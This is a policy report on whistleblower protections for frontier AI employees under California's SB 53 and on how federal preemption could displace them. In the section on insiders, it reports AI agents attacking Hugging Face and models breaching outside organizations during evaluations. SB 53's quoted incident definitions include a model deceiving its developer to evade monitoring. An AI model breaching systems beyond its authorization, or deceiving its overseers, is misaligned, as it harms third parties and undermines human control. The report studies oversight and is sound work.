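# State Whistleblower Protections for Frontier AI Workers under Federal Preemption

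## What whistleblower protection and federal preemption are

Whistleblower protection is a legal bar on punishing or silencing a worker who reports danger or lawbreaking. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than a set amount of computing (usually 10^26 operations). These employees may report catastrophic risks, which are roughly foreseeable dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The group is small. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

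A federal law could cancel this protection. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called federal preemption. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would preempt state laws on frontier AI. A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would bar retaliation against AI workers nationwide. Congress could pass preemption or whistleblower protection alone, or combine them in one statute. If it passed only preemption, and the law covered whistleblower rules, an engineer in San Francisco could lose her state protection without gaining a federal one. If it passed both, she would have a federal right that replaced or added to her state right, and the two would differ in some details.

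### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Any whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, and what happens if the employer retaliates. The trucking provision of the federal Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 is a simple example.

The Surface Transportation Assistance Act protects private-sector drivers, mechanics and freight handlers, among others. It also protects independent contractors, but only while they are personally operating a commercial vehicle, according to *Whistleblower Protection for Commercial Motor Vehicle Workers*, from the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Workers the law doesn't cover have no claim under it, however serious the danger they report.

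OSHA's *Commercial Motor Carrier Workers Have Rights!* lists among drivers' rights reporting a violation of a commercial vehicle safety or security rule and refusing to break one, for instance by declining to drive an unsafe truck. Tying protection to violations works fairly well in trucking, where federal rules are detailed and a dangerous truck is often an unlawful one. It works much less well in AI. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A whistleblower law for AI therefore has to specify whether it protects reports of danger when nobody has broken a rule.

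Lawyers use the term "protected disclosure" for a report that meets a law's conditions on content, recipient and good faith. The trucking law lets a worker report to a supervisor or to the authorities. Its text, which OSHA reproduces in *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, covers a worker who has filed a complaint or testified in a proceeding. It also forbids an employer to retaliate merely because it believes a worker is about to file a complaint. Other laws protect reports to a narrower or wider set of recipients, so the same facts may be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in a call to a journalist.

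The last part is the remedy. Retaliation in trucking includes firing, demotion, blacklisting, cuts in pay or hours, and threats. The worker has 180 days to complain to OSHA. The employer may be liable if the report was what a 2012 OSHA fact sheet calls a "contributing factor" in its decision, and the worker need not show that it was the only reason. An older sheet, *Rights of Trucking Employees Involved in Safety Activities*, adds that the Secretary of Labor investigates and that the law permits immediate reinstatement.

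The standard of proof can decide a case because few employers cite a worker's report as the reason for firing them. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and outsiders have almost no way to check.

### How federal law displaces state law

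Congress can displace a state law explicitly or by implication. In both cases, the Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it mainly in the text of the federal law, according to the standard account, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023).

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this clause stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on the content and format of fare advertising.

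The reach of such a clause can depend on two or three words. Courts read "related to" broadly, though not without limit. A similar clause for trucking companies adds "with respect to the transportation of property", and because of that phrase the Court allowed a car owner's state claims over the storage and disposal of his towed car. A railroad safety statute displaces state rules only where a federal regulation is "covering" the same subject. Federal speed limits therefore defeated a claim that a train had gone too fast, but federal crossing regulations did not defeat a claim about missing warning devices. A clause that preempts state "requirements" normally includes duties that judges have developed through the common law, but the Court read "a law or regulation" in a boat safety statute to mean only enacted rules. That difference matters to workers because some retaliation suits rest on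 common law rather than a whistleblower statute.

In field preemption, Congress has not written such a clause, but federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that states have no room to regulate. Pennsylvania once required foreign nationals to register with the state, pay a fee and carry a card. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Court struck down the requirement because Congress had already set up a complete registration scheme. Once federal law occupies a field, even state rules that agree with it are preempted. For that reason, the Court has been wary of inferring field preemption, and it has said that a detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself.

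Conflict preemption takes two forms. One is impossibility, which applies when no one can comply with both the federal and the state law. The Court's example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling those with less than 8%, which together would bar the sale of every avocado. Two laws against retaliation will rarely conflict in this way, since an employer can obey both by not retaliating.

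The second form preempts state laws that stand as an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff claimed under state law that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among several restraint systems to lower costs and let the public get used to airbags. The Court held that the state claim would defeat that purpose. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon this form of preemption, arguing that it lets judges strike down state laws based on goals that Congress never enacted. Theirs was a minority view as of the primer's 2023 edition.

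#### General applicability and the presumption against preemption

A generally applicable state law, meaning one that covers businesses at large, sometimes survives preemption where a law aimed at the federally regulated industry would not. Federal law occupies the field of interstate gas wholesaling, but in *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015) the Supreme Court allowed state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines because the antitrust law applied to all businesses, not just gas companies. By the same reasoning, a state statute that forbids every employer to punish whistleblowers would be more likely to survive than one written for AI developers alone. But the Court has applied this distinction only in certain settings, and Congress can override it with clear language.

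The presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation that has weakened, also favors the states. Under it, courts do not read a federal statute as displacing the states' historic powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The Court relied on the presumption in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), when it let a patient's state claim over a drug's warning label proceed, even though the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century.

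In 2016, in a case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court suggested that the presumption against preemption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Since then, the federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits have dropped the presumption in such cases, while the Third Circuit still applies it in areas that states have traditionally regulated. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so a state lawyer defending SB 53 there against an express preemption clause could not count on the presumption.

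#### Savings clauses, floors and ceilings

Congress often limits a preemption clause with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the statute leaves in force. For example, a savings clause for generally applicable laws would protect a whistleblower statute that covers all employers but not one that covers only AI developers.

A savings clause does not always protect state-law claims from preemption. The car safety statute in *Geier* provided that meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. The Court accepted that this provision kept the airbag claim outside the express preemption clause, but still held the claim preempted as an obstacle to federal policy. A bill's effect on state law therefore depends on what its preemption clause covers, what its savings clause restores, and whether a court would find an implied conflict despite both.

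The last distinction is between floor preemption, which displaces only state rules weaker than the federal one, and ceiling preemption, which displaces stricter rules too. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor. A state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent with the statute, so it stands. The Federal Meat Inspection Act sets a ceiling by forbidding states to impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules on that ground, although slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules. Courts can also infer a ceiling where the text has none, as they did for airbags.

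A federal floor is harder to apply to a whistleblower law than to a rule that sets a single number, because a whistleblower law has four parts and a state may be more generous on one and less generous on another. For example, a state might protect contractors, whom the federal law omits, but give them half as long to file a complaint. Whether that state law is stronger or weaker than the federal one depends on whether a court compares the two statutes as wholes or part by part. If a bill sets a floor without specifying the method of comparison, judges will have to choose one.

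### Why an executive order or a policy statement is not enough

The Supremacy Clause is a rule for choosing between laws, and it favors federal law only where that law is valid, as the worker advocacy group A Better Balance explains in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017). The clause grants the federal government no power of its own, so a president who wants to displace a state statute needs an act of Congress or authority that Congress has already delegated.

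President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that the administration considers onerous. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to take steps toward preemption. Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the order cannot preempt any state law directly, that the FCC has authority over communications providers and not over AI companies, and that the Justice Department has no special power to sway a court. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption, but Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises companies, reached a similar conclusion.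 In *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the firm wrote that the agency initiatives were unlikely to have a legal basis for broad preemption, and it told businesses to plan on continuing to comply with state law.

Agencies are in a somewhat stronger position than the president, because a regulation issued under authority from Congress can preempt state law, as the airbag rule did. It is less clear that a policy statement, which announces how an agency reads the law, can do the same. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).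 In a 2019 opinion, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that an agency's policy can preempt state law, but that opinion accompanied a refusal to hear a case and is not binding.

Executive pressure can still change state law in other ways. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled.

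### Where matters stood in early December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a preemption statute nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill on 15 May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block; it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the White House asked for a national standard on 20 March 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June that, as Semafor reported, combined whistleblower protections with three years of preemption, and they introduced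 the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill built on floor preemption, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, Butler said he did not expect a comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident that one would.

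## Why catastrophic AI risks depend on insiders to report them

A right to report danger helps the public only if workers know things that the authorities can't easily find out. A trucking inspector can stop a vehicle at the roadside and check its brakes, but the authorities have few such chances with frontier AI. Most of the facts relevant to a catastrophe stay inside a few companies, and outsiders may learn them too late to act.

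### What outsiders cannot see

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model to reveal what it can do, and sees the results first. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and to write working attacks on them without human guidance. This account comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic made the result public, but if a developer kept such a result to itself, outsiders without access to the model would have little chance of discovering it.

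Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Customers don't have access to the models at that stage, so their complaints can't reveal dangerous behavior. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", which suggests that it thought OpenAI had been evaluating them afterward.

Security lapses are also hard to see from outside the company. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaves the original in place and has good reason to hide the theft.

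Departures from a safety plan are even harder to detect from outside. Frontier developers publish plans that set out which capabilities would trigger which safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell from a plan whether the company follows it. The index found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. If executives did override that group, only the people in the meeting and anyone they told would know.

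Regulators and courts usually learn from harm that has already happened. Truck crashes are common enough for investigators to find patterns in them, and injured people bring lawsuits that force companies to produce documents. Some AI harms come to light this way too. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. But outsiders may not notice any smaller incidents before a catastrophe on the scale that these laws address. A near miss in a laboratory injures nobody, so nobody sues, and no regulator investigates unless someone reports it.

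Audits and mandatory incident reports, which the pending federal proposals also address, close only part of this gap. An auditor works from test logs, access records and meeting notes that the company keeps and hands over. If staff never logged a test, or a manager decided that an event did not count as an incident, the auditor may find nothing wrong, even though the employee who ran the test would know what happened.

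The 2026 incidents in which laboratories' AI agents reached outside systems give some idea of how long such events take to come to light. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month, so the public may have been unaware of the earliest breach for three months or more. OpenAI took no more than five days to report an incident of 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India.

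Companies made all of these disclosures themselves. The Hugging Face case also shows a limit of the argument for relying on insiders. Employees can report only what they know, and OpenAI apparently took about a week to work out what its own agents had done.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

An employee who knows of a danger may have signed a contract that forbids her to mention it. In May 2024 the news site Vox described OpenAI's agreement for departing staff, in a passage quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison 2024). It barred them for life from criticizing the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all her vested equity, the stake in the company she had already earned as pay. Vox thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

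Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement terms (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Altman's answer is only a partial defense, because a threat can silence employees even if the company never carries it out. When they decide whether to speak, they can't know that it won't.

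Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, the 13 insiders published their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, all from OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

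The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, they argued, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so.

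They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enter into or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets;
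- not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process, where one existed, before going public. The letter is good evidence that some staff felt unable to speak, but because it described no specific danger that a company had concealed, it is much weaker evidence of how serious their concerns were.

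### What the companies' own policies promise

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, shortly before the dispute over its exit agreements. In October 2024 it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations, given that it followed a damaging public row.

OpenAI has since broadened its policy. The version OpenAI (2024) published listed violations of AI safety laws, regulations or company policies as reportable. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. This addresses the objection in the letter that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity. Staff may also report to any government body, including Congress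 and the California attorney general, without telling the company first.

OpenAI has a firmer process for reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, than for AI safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, absent extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Its compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or it may pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

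The policy also falls well short of the letter's fourth demand. OpenAI counts unauthorized disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees were still forbidden to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. The main text protects employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, although eight of the letter's thirteen signatories had already left their companies.

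The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their policies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive such policy at any frontier company. Its main remaining objection was that an internal policy generally creates no right a worker can enforce in court unless the company clearly says so. The standard American employment contract also lets the employer dismiss staff at will, and a company can rewrite its own policy. If preemption removed state protections without a federal replacement, workers would have to rely heavily on such promises.

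Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, published in December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of its safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria drawn mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave zero wherever it had no information.

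| Company | Public document | Overall score | Confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports | Protection for going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety plan | 5.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Google | Code of conduct | 5.6 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | None | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
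| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | None | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough. Google's and Meta's depend heavily on the companies' own survey answers, which outsiders can't check against a published policy. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a line that lets the company write back to anonymous employees. A more informative result is that all nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their systems work, for instance by tracking how many reports end in retaliation.

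Some staff seem not to trust these channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system, and some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. AIWI is an advocacy group and does not give the number of interviews. It also cites a 2021 report to Congress, which found that three-quarters of award recipients in the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first tried to raise the matter internally. If AI workers behave similarly, a weak internal channel will be the first obstacle for most of them.

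Most of the public disputes between AI companies and their workers in early 2026 did not concern catastrophic risk. In January, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as its reason. An engineer at Google DeepMind told a British employment tribunal that the company had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, which Google disputes. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case shows that a large AI developer still enforces non-disparagement agreements. The scarcity of disputes over catastrophic risk may mean that few employees have had such a danger to report, or that those who did kept quiet or had their concerns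 resolved internally. The public record doesn't show which.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

AI has produced so few cases that advocates often turn to fraud, where researchers can count who exposed what. The best-known academic study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In its sample of 216 securities class actions, employees had exposed about 18% of the frauds. A 2007 version of the paper put employees at 19%, industry regulators at 16% and the media at 14%, and no group accounted for more than a fifth. Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to differences in access to information, the factor that matters most for AI.

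Tips look more important in a much broader set of cases from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyzes 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median loss was $104,000, so the data include many thefts far smaller than the scandals in the academic study. Investigators chose to submit these cases, and ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent all occupational fraud.

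Both studies cover only discovered frauds, so they show who exposed those frauds but not what share of all fraud insiders reveal.

A third line of research looks at whether internal reporting prevents trouble. According to AIWI's summary, a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and the reporting system may explain only part of it, because firms where managers listen may attract more reports and also break fewer laws. Still, the result is evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a badly run company.

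How well the fraud evidence applies to AI depends on what the employee is reporting. It applies fairly well to reports that a company skipped a test its safety plan required, hid a result from an outside evaluator or told a regulator something false. Like fraud, these are past events that leave records, so an investigator can establish whether they happened. The fraud evidence may even understate the role of insiders in AI cases, because customers supplied 21% of the tips in ACFE's cases and journalists exposed a good share of the large corporate frauds, and neither group can see an unreleased model. This last point is an inference, since nobody has counted AI cases by who exposed them.

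Other reports are forecasts, for example that a model will soon be able to help someone make a pathogen, or that its safeguards will fail under pressure. Bank records can't confirm a forecast as they can a report of fraud, competent colleagues may disagree about it, and if the company acts on the warning, nobody may learn whether it was right. The fraud studies offer little guidance on how often such warnings would be correct, so they don't show that insiders have a good record of predicting catastrophes.

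### Objections to relying on insiders

#### Mistaken alarms

Employees can misjudge risks. An engineer may see an alarming test result from one team without knowing about the safeguards another team has built, and a regulator that acted on her report could delay a useful product for no benefit. OpenAI correctly warns staff in its policy that safety concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements".

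Legal protection lets an employee keep her job, whether or not anyone believes her report, while someone with the power to demand the rest of the evidence checks it. If she is wrong, the regulator and the company lose some time. Protection depends on good faith, so a worker who knowingly makes a false report gets none.

Dyck and colleagues found that paying people who expose fraud against the government affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. If large payments did not encourage such suits, a rule against retaliation is unlikely to do so. This evidence is less reassuring for forecasts of harm, which a regulator can't assess without technical staff of its own. An agency without such staff could as easily ignore a correct warning as overreact to a false one.

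#### Trade secrets and security-sensitive details

Even an accurate disclosure can do harm. A published account of how a model defeats a safeguard could help an attacker, and an account of how a company trains its models could help a rival or a foreign government.

Most of this risk comes from publication, which a law can leave unprotected. A regulator can receive sensitive details in confidence, and the employee often needs to reveal very little. For example, a report that a company skipped a required test is useful even if it doesn't describe the model. The letter's signatories accepted this kind of limit in 2024, when they agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

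The remaining disagreement is about what an employee may do when the authorities fail to act. European law allows public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time or when the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI lists those circumstances in the appendix to its own policy. The company therefore already operates under this rule in Europe, which makes it harder to argue that the rule would be unworkable in the United States. But a mistaken publication can't be undone, and the case for allowing only confidential reports is strong when a document would help someone build a weapon.

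#### Independent auditors

If outside experts inspected every frontier developer, the public might not need to rely on employees who risk their careers. Evidence on corporate fraud offers some support for this view. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened corporate auditing and oversight, and slightly more than 50% afterwards.

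In the same figures, close to half of the frauds still came to light through people with no such duty, even though auditors in that field have long-established standards and companies must keep detailed accounts. AI auditing has neither advantage yet. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller safety plans published by the leading American developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Auditors are also badly placed to detect the intentional deception of external evaluators, which the institute lists among the matters that staff should be free to report.

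Good audits would probably reduce the number of dangers that only an employee could reveal. They would also make employees' reports more useful, since an auditor who receives a tip knows which records to ask for. The auditors' staff may also discover dangers, but a law that protects only the developer's employees would not cover them.

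## What state laws protect now

California and Connecticut already have whistleblower rules written for frontier AI companies, and similar rules take effect in Illinois on 1 January 2027. New York's frontier AI law has none, so workers there depend on a general statute that is in some respects more generous than California's AI-specific one. Utah's legislature considered its own rules in 2026 but did not pass them. California's statute deserves the closest reading because much of the wording in the Illinois and Connecticut laws follows it.

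### SB 53's employee provisions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added safety and publication duties for frontier developers to the state's Business and Professions Code, and whistleblower rules to its Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. The whistleblower rules have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The text of the main section, 1107.1, is the same in FindLaw's version of the code, current to that date, as in the bill the governor signed.

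#### Who is a covered employee

The protection belongs to a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorization, and death, injury or property damage results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
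- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A biologist who tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen clearly qualifies, as does a security engineer who protects the model's weights. A salesperson who happens to learn that the company hid a test result does not. A researcher who trains models may qualify, depending on whether a court thinks handling these risks is part of her job.

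The definition therefore depends on an employee's duties, not her knowledge. This is odd, because insiders are valuable mainly for what they know. It also gives the company some influence over who qualifies, since the company assigns the duties.

The definition covers only employees, which excludes contractors, unpaid advisers and the staff of outside evaluators. The chapter does not mention former employees either. A court might still protect someone whose employer fired her for a report she made while employed, since otherwise firing her would end her protection. Someone who reports to the authorities only after resigning has a much weaker claim. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could affect staff on government projects.

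#### What an employee may report

A covered employee may report on two grounds. Both require her to have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the problem, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

The first ground is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This ground applies even if nobody has broken a law, which addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower rules leave out dangers that are still legal. But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The deaths, injuries or damage must all come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer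 or user.

Many serious harms fail this test. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred people to kill themselves in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. An engineer who objects to a lawful military use has no claim on this ground, because the legislature excluded risks from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The Labor Code definition is wider than the matching one in the Business and Professions Code in that it covers dangers from any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), including a frontier developer's smaller models.

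The second ground is a violation of SB 53's own safety and publication duties. All frontier developers must:

- publish a report on each new model they release;
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

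Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates) must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

An employee who reports on the second ground does not have to show danger. If a large developer's framework requires a test before release and the company skips it, she can report that even if she thinks the model is harmless. This protection is weaker when the framework is vague, because there is little in it to violate. Employees of a frontier developer below the revenue threshold have no framework to invoke.

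#### Who may receive the report

Covered employees may report to the California attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Covered employees may use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. According to Tofigh Law, the hotline is confidential and passes calls on to the right government body.

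The list of permitted recipients omits journalists, nonprofit groups, independent researchers and state legislators. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives developers' incident reports and must set up a way for the public to report incidents. An employee who reported that way would need protection from another law. The act does not define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts. Within the company, a compliance lawyer who has no authority over the employee and no responsibility for AI risk is not a permitted recipient.

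The attorney general may forward an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Those required considerations do not include the employee's identity, but the report is exempt from the state's public records law.

#### Contracts and retaliation

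Section 1107.1 bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company therefore could not use an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 to stop a safety researcher from writing to the attorney general. The section would not stop the company from forbidding the researcher to criticize it in a newspaper.

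The ban on retaliation is awkwardly drafted. Read literally, it prohibits only a rule, policy or contract that "retaliates against" an employee, so it may not cover a manager who fires someone in anger rather than under a policy. A court would probably read it as a ban on retaliation itself, because the later paragraphs on proof and injunctions are written as if an employee can sue over an action taken against her, and the legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally.

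#### Notices and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice posted in each workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and obtain an acknowledgment. A company that chooses the annual notice must decide which employees are covered, so an engineer who receives one learns that her employer considers her protected.

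A large frontier developer must also run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from covered employees. The developer must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, so in practice it needs a way to reply to employees without knowing their names. Officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director whom the employee accuses does not receive that material. This makes it harder for middle managers to hide a warning, though the section doesn't require the board to act on one.

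An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the retaliation ban protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still lack protection under section 1107.1 if her identity came out.

The state can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its publication, reporting or framework duties. Those penalties do not apply to retaliation, a missing notice or a missing internal channel.

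#### Proof and remedies

An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. If she does, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported.

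Suppose a safety engineer reports in March that her company skipped a required test, and in May the company lays her off with 30 others. The timing and a few hostile emails might be enough to show that the report contributed to her layoff. The company would then need strong evidence of an independent reason to include her, such as a February plan to close her whole team. A general reason for the layoff would not be enough.

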